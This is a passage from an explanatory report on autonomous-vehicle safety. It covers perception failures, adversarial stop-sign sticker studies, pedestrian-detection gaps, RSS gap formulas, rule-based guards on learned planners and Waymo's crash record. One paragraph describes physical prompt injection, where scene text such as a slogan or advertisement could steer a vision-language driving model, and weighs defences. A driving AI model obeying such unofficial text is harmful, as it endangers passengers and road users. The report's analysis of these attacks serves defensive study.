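| Three networks compared, lidar | STU | 5.2% | 58.1% |

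*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which also combines images and text, reports a false-positive rate of 2.3% on the pasted objects in Fishyscapes. In an image of two million pixels, that means 46,000 are wrongly flagged. Together they would fill a square more than 200 pixels on each side, easily large enough to look like an obstacle. OoDDINO's rate of 0.06% leaves about 1,200. These tests count pixels and don't measure how often a car would brake when nothing is there. They are also small, and developers have had years to tune their methods to them.

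The lidar result is far worse. A lidar scan in STU has around 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to an unfamiliar object. If the object has 50 points, the best baseline has to wrongly flag about 58,000 ordinary points to catch 95% of the object's points. Its average precision of 5.2% is still about 100 times better than random guessing.

The researchers had adapted these baselines from camera methods. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) have since tested methods designed for lidar on the same dataset, so 5.2% is best read as a starting point. The figure reflects the network's difficulty in recognising that the laser points from a chair belong to something unfamiliar, not a failure of lidar to detect the chair. An occupancy method could mark the chair's space as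 filled without recognising the chair as unfamiliar.

Nekrasov and colleagues labelled objects up to 150 metres away in STU but scored only those within 50 metres that had at least five laser points, partly because the main training data had no labels beyond 50 metres. A car travelling at 65 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop, so a perfect score would not show that a car could stop in time for a chair on a motorway.

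### Altered stop signs

Every developer intends self-driving software to recognize stop signs, but changes to a sign's surface can make the software misread it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. A classifier read the altered sign as a different sign, which the researchers had chosen in advance, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. One of their altered stop signs was read as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

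The researchers had built the classifiers and had full access to them. They also gave the classifiers images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the effect did not carry over to networks that both find and classify signs. Eykholt's team replied that such detectors were outside the scope of its paper, and extended its method to one of them in later work. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed to fool a commercial car's sign reader consistently in real driving.

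Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a broader test on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. They altered stop signs and 25 mph signs using three published methods meant to hide a sign from the software. They designed the alterations on public neural networks, without access to the cars' software, and drove each car towards each sign three times.

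Of 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, 28 had no effect. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an alteration that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. But 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that the published methods don't transfer reliably to commercial cars.

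Wang and colleagues think memory is one major reason. In three of the four cars, the software kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it. It retained the sign even when the team showed it for as little as one second and then hid it for up to a minute. An alteration can hide a sign from such a car only if it works every time the software could otherwise detect the sign.

Suppose that an alteration hides the sign in a fraction s of detection opportunities, that there are n opportunities, and that each is independent of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach is

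sⁿ

With s at 85%, close to the drive-by figure from 2017, the chance falls to 20% after 10 opportunities and 4% after 20. The real decline is probably slower, because neighbouring video frames look alike and the system tends to fail on them together. Wang and colleagues calculate that some methods with published success rates of 50% to 90% would succeed no more than 6.6% of the time against a system with this kind of memory.

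The same memory that gives some protection against hidden signs also makes false signs more dangerous. If software wrongly detects a sign in a fraction f of opportunities and remembers every detection, the chance of at least one false sign in n opportunities is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 10% and n is 20, this is 88%. The designers presumably added the memory for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a speed limit in force after a lorry blocks the camera's view.

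But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every alteration, and the car that twice missed the stop sign had it. The altered signs may not have suited the cars' networks, because the researchers designed the signs using different networks.

The tests may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on top of a car park. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign. At 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds, so the software has far fewer chances to detect the sign. The cars' sign readers were driver-assistance features, so the results are weak evidence about robotaxis, which may also have the stop sign on a stored map.

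### Models that read text in the scene

Some researchers now use vision-language models for driving. These networks take in images and text and can answer questions in words. In principle, such a model could interpret a handwritten "bridge out" board, which a classifier with a fixed list of signs could not. But *LMAD* (2025), which presents one such driving model, reports that these models still have difficulty with signs such as "no entry" when the sign is not distinct enough in the image.

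A car that can respond to a written warning may also respond to text with no authority, such as a slogan on a T-shirt or a picture of a stop sign in an advertisement. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers deliberate attempts to exploit this problem. There is little published evidence on production cars. As with remote assistants' answers, the danger would depend on whether the planner treats the model's answer as a command or as evidence.

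Designers could tell the car to obey only text on official signs that agree with the map. The car would then ignore the T-shirt, but it would also ignore the handwritten board at the broken bridge, the sort of case they might want such a model to handle. A compromise would be to let unofficial text make the car more cautious but never less. A prankster with a placard could then stop the car but not send it through a red light.

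Reading a scene correctly doesn't guarantee a safe response to it either. *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that driving benchmarks for these models mostly test whether they describe a scene correctly or reason consistently, not whether this leads to safer braking or yielding. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), one of the tested models, LLaVA-NeXT, decided to yield only about 1% of the time, even when the models had predicted that a pedestrian intended to cross and that the car would need to stop. A test of its descriptions alone could have made it look competent.

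### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

A company that wants its car to avoid pedestrians presumably wants it to protect all of them equally. None of the planners described earlier has a rule that states this goal. Whether the car achieves it depends largely on which people its perception system fails to detect.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight research detectors on four sets of street images, with age labels for about 20,000 pedestrians and skin-tone labels for about 3,500. In the first version of their paper, the detectors missed an average of 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults. They also missed 38.6% of darker-skinned people and 31.1% of lighter-skinned people.

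Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced almost all of the skin-tone gap, with differences of 31 and 28 points. The gap for the other six averaged about 0.2 points. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a revised and renamed version of the paper, reports an average skin-tone gap of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The age gap remains, with the detectors missing 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults.

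A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, had already helped spread the first figures. An earlier study, described in Planetizen's *Study*, had also found that detection was about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* concludes that a claim in The Atlantic that self-driving cars are "less able to detect people of color" appears to be entirely false.

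The revised results support much of that criticism, though they don't rule out a smaller difference at night. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. None of these studies tested a Waymo car. The detectors used only camera images, while a Waymo car also has lidar and radar, which don't measure skin colour.

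The evidence about children is much stronger. In the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, all eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by 13 to 28 percentage points. Even Faster R-CNN, which missed the fewest adults (7%), missed 28% of children.

Size probably explains much of this, since children look smaller in an image and detectors have more trouble with small figures. A 1.1-metre child 39 metres away looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 60 metres. If a detector can only pick out figures at least that tall in the image, the car will be 21 metres closer to the child than to the adult when it detects them. At 30 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop, so the delay may not matter in daylight on a clear street. It matters much more at higher speeds or when parked cars hide the child.

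A car that misses a person in one image may still detect them, because its software gets many images a second and can combine them. The published rates are better evidence of who is harder to detect than of how often a car would hit someone.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested whether detection varied with posture instead of age or skin tone, using eight detectors and 194,909 images of pedestrians from European cities. The detectors more often missed people with parallel legs, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side. Missing people seen from the side is worrying because someone crossing the road usually appears side-on to an approaching car.

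The confidence threshold also had a large effect on how many pedestrians the detectors missed. The detector ALFNet missed 7% when the researchers accepted all its detections and 61% when they required a confidence of at least 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector, missed 1% and 11% respectively. Engineers could set a lower threshold for small figures, especially near schools, and accept more false alarms.

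Clothing can also affect detection. AAA, an American motoring organisation, tested cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the share of night-time impacts the cars avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. But when AAA dressed the pedestrian in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear so that human drivers can see them, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

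Developers can check for such differences only if their test data identify the groups. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) found that two widely used pedestrian video datasets, PIE and JAAD, have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users. It identified only one public dataset that labels all three groups. A detector could perform poorly on wheelchair users without lowering its overall score enough for anyone to notice.

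A car that detected all pedestrians equally well might still treat them unequally, because it also has to decide whether to yield. UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* reports that human drivers yield less often to men, to people with darker skin and to people who look homeless. Chandra Bhat, who leads the research, warns that a car trained on footage of those drivers would copy them. This is the same imitation learning problem described in the previous section, but a bias against some pedestrians is harder to notice than a rolling stop.

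The 2026 yielding benchmark offers some evidence of such differences in vision-language models. Qwen-2.5-VL yielded to 7% of pedestrians with "fair white" skin and to none with "dark" skin. The direction matches Bhat's concern, but the result is hard to interpret because the model has a more basic fault, which is that it rarely yielded to pedestrians of any skin tone. For a driving model that normally yields, developers could adapt the simulation test suggested for stop signs and change only the pedestrian's appearance.

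## Coded planners and safety checks combined with learned components

A coded rule, such as the stop-sign rule that Tesla could add to its network, can check a learned planner's output without driving the car. Some developers let a network propose a path, which must pass a coded safety check before the car may follow it. Others connect a learned perception system to a hand-written planner. In both designs, the coded part usually relies on a network's estimate of the road, which limits the mistakes it can catch.

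### A formula for the gap to the car in front

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical definition of careful driving. Later safety checks have borrowed from it. All three authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. A follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), describes RSS as a "safety seal" for a self-driving car's decisions. Any kind of planner can be used as long as it obeys the limits RSS sets.

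RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't prevent other vehicles from hitting it. The model turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

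For the first rule, the minimum gap between a car and the one in front is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max)

v_r is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the gap, and v_f is the speed of the front car. ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

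Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres while braking. The minimum gap is therefore 43.2 metres.

When the gap is smaller than this, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder from the end of its response time until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not move off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the one in front. The gap is safe when the car first moves off. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software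 decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for travel along the lane.

A proof of this kind isn't possible for a learned planner, but the proof depends on values that designers choose. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it. Designers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, which removes the last term and raises the minimum gap to 68.2 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to help set the values.

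Some of the designers' choices determine when a car is to blame for a collision. Under RSS, cars have priority on some roads with pavements and may assume that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If someone steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not considered responsible. A car can therefore obey every rule and still hit someone a more cautious driver would have slowed down for.

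RSS also compares the car with each other road user separately and then applies the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation fast and prevents the limits from contradicting each other. But RSS, like Cruise's planner in San Francisco, does not work out whether two other road users are about to hit each other.

### The same formula with a wrong speed

Suppose the real gap in the example is 40 metres, which is too short. If perception estimates the front car's speed at 22 m/s instead of 20, the last term rises from 25 metres to about 30, so the formula requires only 37.9 metres and the unsafe gap passes the check. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds as the formula allows, the rear car needs 68.2 metres to stop but has only 65, and it hits the stationary front car at about 5 m/s (11 mph).

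An error in the other direction causes needless braking. If perception reads 18 m/s, the required gap rises to 47.9 metres, and a safe gap of 45 metres fails the check. If perception misses the front car altogether, the software cannot calculate a required gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first develop their driving policy assuming that the car perceives its surroundings perfectly, then consider two dangerous kinds of perception error: a "safety-critical miss", which makes a dangerous situation look safe, and a "safety-critical ghost", which makes a safe one look dangerous. They argue that moderate measurement errors rarely cause either, because a car that drives comfortably stays well away from the minimum gap. This is only partly reassuring, because the minimum gap in the example is already more than two seconds, and they acknowledge that motorway drivers often keep less than one and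 a half.

Their main defence against missed dangers and false alarms is to build three sensing sub-systems on different technologies. Each sub-system decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the system follows the majority. The table shows why they chose three. It assumes that each sub-system misses 1% of dangers, raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, and fails independently of the others.

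| Arrangement | Misses per 10,000 dangers | False alarms per 10,000 safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| One sub-system | 100 | 100 |
| Two, either can brake | 1 | 199 |
| Two, both must agree | 199 | 1 |
| Three, majority decides | 3 | 3 |

In the paper's general version, each sub-system has a probability of at most p of a miss, and the same for a ghost. The probability that the majority makes either error is then at most

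6·c·p²

where c measures how strongly the sub-systems' errors are linked. It is 1 if they are independent. With p at one in 100,000 hours and c at 1, the bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours, just under the paper's target of one. The paper concludes that developers could test each sub-system separately on something like 100,000 hours of driving, instead of testing the whole system on a billion.

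The weak point is c. If a tenth of one sub-system's misses coincide with misses by a second, the two miss a danger together once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the target rate, and they outvote the third. Developers who tested each sub-system separately would not measure this overlap. Even if they ran two of them side by side for 100,000 hours, they would probably see no joint miss, since the expected number is only 0.1.

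Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that different sensors make different mistakes. In fog, a camera may miss a car, while droplets may reflect lidar pulses and cause a false detection. This argument is plausible for weather, but less so for an object that is hard for every sensor to detect, such as the woman under the front of the Cruise car, who was largely hidden by its bodywork.

Mobileye has since developed a related design that it calls "true redundancy", which its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes as two completely separate self-driving systems. According to a column republished by smartlab.news, one system uses only cameras and the other uses lidar and radar, but their errors won't be entirely independent and both systems feed a single planner. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Shashua limited RSS to planning errors in a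 2025 talk and assigned other kinds of error to other methods.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA say about their checks

Waymo calls the validation layer that checks its planner's paths a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", which is a reason not to rely on one network alone.

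Unlike RSS, the layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, according to Waymo. It could therefore make unexpected mistakes of its own.

The validation layer also seems to rely on the main model's perception. In its 2025 description, Waymo wrote that the model's list of objects makes safety validation possible while the car is driving. The decoder that generates the car's path also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the model failed to detect a pedestrian, the layer might therefore approve a path that would hit them. Waymo calls the layer independent, and it may process some sensor data separately, but Waymo doesn't mention this in either post.

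Neither post includes test results for the layer. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many bad paths it blocks, how many it lets through and how often it blocks a good one. The only public evidence comes from failures. Months after the company described the layer, its cars failed to recognise closure signs in Phoenix and entered closed freeway lanes. A check that received the same wrong input would have had no basis for blocking those paths. But these failures don't show how many others the layer prevented.

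The chipmaker NVIDIA also sells driving software to car manufacturers. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, it combines an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack" of mostly rule-based functions. Turing Post, citing NVIDIA's Ali Kani, says the learned side is Alpamayo, the company's family of driving models, and the classical side provides verification and explicit guardrails. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes Alpamayo as paired with "independent safety checks".

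NVIDIA claims that the two sides provide redundancy in both sensing and planning. If so, its design could catch some objects that the learned side misses. How well this works depends on how many sensors and networks the two sides share, and on which side takes priority when they disagree. Uber switched off the Volvo's own braking system partly because the brakes had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting commands from that system and Uber's.

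The CLA has won a top safety award from Euro NCAP. This independent award covers the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash, but it does not measure how often the classical stack corrects a bad plan from the learned one. NVIDIA describes the CLA's driving function as "Level 2++", so a human driver is still there to correct both stacks.

### Sixteen textbook planners on one model's perception

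Researchers can test the division of labour between perception and planning more directly by replacing one part and keeping the other. Look (2026) did this in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* with UniAD, an end-to-end research model from 2023. UniAD tracks objects, maps the road and forecasts how other road users will move, and a learned planner then chooses the path. Look replaced only this planner and froze the rest of the model.

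He built sixteen replacements by pairing each of four textbook methods for finding a path with each of four for choosing the car's motion along it. The best combination starts with hybrid A*, which searches for a path that the car can physically steer around stationary obstacles. An optimiser then adjusts steering and speed over the next three seconds to minimise a set of penalties, much like the planner formula in the first section. The optimiser compares the car's planned position at each moment with the forecast position of every other road user.

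All the planners drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, generates realistic camera images and inserts extra cars. They used no detailed map and passed their paths to the same controller that UniAD's planner used. Look had tuned the textbook planners on another dataset and did not adjust them for HUGSIM. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort.

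UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher and seven lower, and the best reached 41.8. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the best planner's gain is about seven times its standard error. The gain varied greatly with what the inserted car was doing:

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain (± standard error) |
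|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

In one scenario, a stationary car was 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds and scored 1. The textbook planner treated the car as an obstacle, passed it on the left and scored 99.

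UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these cases, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception software. Look attributes those 31 crashes to UniAD's planner, because its perception was good enough for another planner to avoid them. This is reasonable for most of the crashes, but in a few the textbook planner may have been lucky. Once the two planners choose different speeds, their simulated cameras are in different places and perception receives different images. A slower planner might also arrive after an undetected car has moved out of the way.

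Perception did not necessarily cause the other 151. In 131 of them, the textbook planner hit a car too. Perception may have missed the car or forecast its path wrongly, or both planners may have planned badly around a car that perception had located correctly. In some cases, perhaps no planner could have avoided the collision. In the remaining 20 runs, by subtraction, the textbook planner neither hit a car nor completed the route. To separate these causes, Look would have to give the planners the true positions of the other cars, which he leaves for future work.

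A coded planner can't correct wrong forecasts from a learned component. When another car steered at the vehicle, UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn, so the textbook planner checked its path against them and found it clear. The outcome then depended mostly on timing. In the textbook planner's largest losses, UniAD's own planner drove faster and had already gone past when the other car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was still in its way.

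The textbook planner also generally started more slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. Look checked whether this caution explained the textbook planner's better score. The textbook planner gained 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds and only 4.0 where it was much slower, so caution can't be the main reason.

The only learned planner in this comparison is a fairly old model, and a newer one might lose by less or win. HUGSIM inserted only cars, so the test did not measure how the planners treat pedestrians. Its score also ignores the direction of traffic, so a planner can use the oncoming lane without a penalty. This may have helped the textbook planners, whose searched paths lost points on another benchmark for cutting through the oncoming lane.

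### A rule-based guard on a learned driver

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, kept the learned planner and added a coded check after it. Their guard receives the network's final steering, throttle and brake command and applies five rules:

- Collision: don't accelerate towards a solid object on the planned path, and brake if the gap becomes too short. This rule uses a stopping distance based on RSS.
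- Speed: stay within an urban speed limit.
- Red light: stop if the car can't safely continue through the junction.
- Pedestrian: yield early to anyone who is in the car's way or about to be.
- Steering: turn less sharply at higher speeds, so the tyres don't lose grip.

The guard reads four signals that the driving system already produces: the detected objects, an overhead map of the scene, the radar returns and the network's planned path.

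Most of the rules use the available distance d and the braking rate b to calculate the highest speed from which the car can still stop, √(2bd). If the stop line at a red light is 12 metres away and b is 4 m/s², that speed is 9.8 m/s. If the car is travelling at 12 m/s and the network commands acceleration, the guard changes the command to braking. The guard always chooses the allowed command closest to the original, so a command that breaks no rule goes through unchanged. If several rules apply, the guard enforces the strictest one, and engineers can trace each correction to the rule that caused it.

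The collision rule has two ways to detect an obstacle. One takes the network's labelled objects and adds their speed from radar. The other uses radar alone and brakes for any solid object on the planned path, whatever its class, so it can react to an animal or debris that the network has never learned to recognise. In one test, the network accelerated towards a painted wall it had mistaken for open road, and the rule intervened. The rule ignores anything outside a corridor around the planned path, so it does not brake for cars parked at the kerb.

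The team added the guard to TransFuser v6, a strong end-to-end research model, without retraining it. They tested it on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark of rare hazards. Its 200 short routes form 100 pairs, and each pair presents the same hazard once with familiar objects and layouts and once with unfamiliar ones. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes without an infraction. The driving score gives partial credit for progress.

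| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard improved driving in situations the network handled poorly and made it slightly worse where the network already drove well. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. The 100 routes were each driven three times, so pedestrian collisions fell from about 19 to 9, and the exact size of that reduction is uncertain. The figures without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than the team's own runs, so part of the difference could be variation between runs.

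With the guard, the share of routes with an infraction for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the car ran out of time more often. On Bench2Drive, whose scenarios were familiar to the network, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that a benchmark shouldn't treat a cautious stop like a collision. That is fair when a car hesitates for a few seconds, but a robotaxi stuck in traffic also creates hazards.

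The guard failed when the network planned a route through the oncoming lane. Stopping was the only safe command, so the car stopped and eventually ran out of time. Unlike Look's textbook planners, the guard can only reject a bad path, not produce a better one. The team states that the guard's corrections are safe only if the perception system detects the hazard correctly.

Two other entries on the same leaderboard read the true state of the scene directly from the simulator instead of perceiving it. PDM-Lite-F2D, a version of a coded planner, completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes without an infraction, while PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, completed 58.0%. Accurate information about the scene was therefore not enough to make the learned planner succeed. The coded planner's name suggests that someone adapted it to this benchmark, which would give it an advantage it wouldn't have on real roads.

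### Where learned planners do better

Newer learned systems have beaten the textbook planners in Look's comparison. WA-JEPA, an end-to-end model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same 436 HUGSIM scenarios, about three points more than the best textbook planner. It did better in the easy and medium scenarios and worse in the hard ones (30.6 compared with 34.8). WA-JEPA has its own perception and its own way of choosing a path, so the scores don't show which produced the advantage. Look also lists higher scores, up to 54.7, from other versions of the simulator, but UniAD's score varies from 25.7 to 34.5 across those versions.

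The nuPlan benchmark removes the influence of perception by giving every planner the true positions of all objects. Look compares published scores on nuPlan's ordinary scenarios and on a harder set. In half the tests, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and in the other half they react to the planner's car.

| Planner | Design | Ordinary, recorded | Ordinary, reacting | Hard, recorded | Hard, reacting |
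|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Coded | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | Coded | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| PLUTO | Learned with rules | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | Learned with rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

Purely learned planners win most clearly on the hard set with recorded traffic, where Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed by 11 points. But the makers of that set chose scenarios in which PDM-Closed does badly, and Look's coded planner comes within a point of Diffusion Planner. On the ordinary scenarios, PDM-Closed has an advantage because it picks its paths with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring. CaRL, which learned from rewards, narrowly beats Look's planner on those scenarios but loses to PDM-Closed.

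The highest-scoring planner in every column combines learning with rules. Adding rule-based refinement to Diffusion Planner raised its score in all four tests, including by 13 points on the hard set with reacting traffic. These results are the best evidence that the combination works, though only for planning with perfect perception.

Learned planners also do well when the test is to match a recorded human path. On nuScenes, simple networks given the car's own speed deviate less from the human driver's path than any of Look's planners. This is weak evidence about safety, because such networks can score well by just continuing the car's current motion.

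### Why a check needs sensing of its own

A safety check is most useful when perception locates the hazard but the planner still chooses a bad path. Look's 31 runs show that this happens in at least one research model, and RSS or a similar rule could reject many such paths. If perception misses the object, even a perfect rule that relies on the same perception will accept the path.

Suppose a fleet meets a million hazards. Perception misses 100 of them, and the planner chooses a path that hits another 100 that perception detected. Without a check, there are 200 crashes. A check that shares the car's perception and stops 99% of the bad paths it can recognise leaves 101. Better rules could prevent only one more crash, because the other 100 involve hazards that perception missed.

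If the check also has a sensor that detects 90% of the objects the main system missed, about 12 crashes remain. If the sensor detects only half of those objects, because many are hard for both systems to detect, about 52 remain. Even then, the car is much safer than one whose check has perfect rules but shares the main system's perception. The radar channel in the guard study is a small example of this approach, as was the braking system that Uber disabled in Tempe, which had its own radar and camera.

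A separate sensor adds its own false alarms, especially if either system can brake the car by itself. Requiring both to agree would prevent most of them, but then the separate sensor could not stop the car for something the main system had missed. Developers could allow the separate sensor to brake only for solid objects on the planned path, as the guard does, or only when a collision is very close. If it brakes too late, the car may not have room to stop.

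A check also covers only the dangers its designers thought of. A rule against hitting solid objects would not have kept the Waymo car in San Antonio out of the flood, however good its sensors, because floodwater isn't solid. The designers would have needed a separate rule for roads that look empty but are unsafe to drive on.

Designers also have to decide what the car does after the check rejects a path. The guard in the simulation usually slows or stops the car, which is acceptable on a town route about 200 metres long. On a freeway, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, so the check needs to have approved a second path in advance, such as one to the hard shoulder.

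## Waymo's overall crash record, and how much it can prove

The recalls and school bus incidents involved a fleet that had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes that figure on its safety page, along with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

### Waymo's figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), produced by Waymo's own safety research programme, is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's rate for each with a human benchmark, the rate at which human drivers crash in the same places. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction relative to the benchmark was in collisions between vehicles at junctions,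 and the rate of single-vehicle crashes with injuries was also significantly lower.

The safety page now applies the same method to almost five times as many miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
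| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer | 74% to 94% |
| Vehicles at a junction, with injury | 15 | 404 | 96% fewer | 94% to 98% |
| One vehicle behind another, with injury | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer | 36% to 58% |

The counts in the first three rows are worked back from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated with the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, as if the human benchmark were exact. They therefore account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark.

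Rear-end crashes fell the least, probably because a car that drives cautiously can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has less control over whether the vehicle behind hits it.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a human crash rate by dividing police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates by official estimates of the miles people drive there. The rate covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, so comparing Waymo's cars against it can't show how well they drive on freeways, where some of them entered closed construction zones.

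The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's record counts only its own car, so the second rate is the fair one to compare it with. Dividing the number of crashes nationwide by total mileage would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are on this measure.

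Under-reporting also makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo must report to NHTSA every crash with an alleged injury, whereas an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises its any-injury benchmark to correct for this, presumably by dividing the police-reported count by 0.68. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious-injury and airbag crashes, so they probably understate its reduction in those crashes.

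Differences in where and when the cars drive are harder to correct for. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it measures average human driving rather than how well an attentive person could drive.

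Waymo made all these decisions, and it has an interest in the result. But it publishes the mileage, crash identifiers and benchmark data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation or change its assumptions.

### What outside researchers found

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They read each company's account of its crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they kept passed or possibly passed this test. The rest included many very minor bumps.

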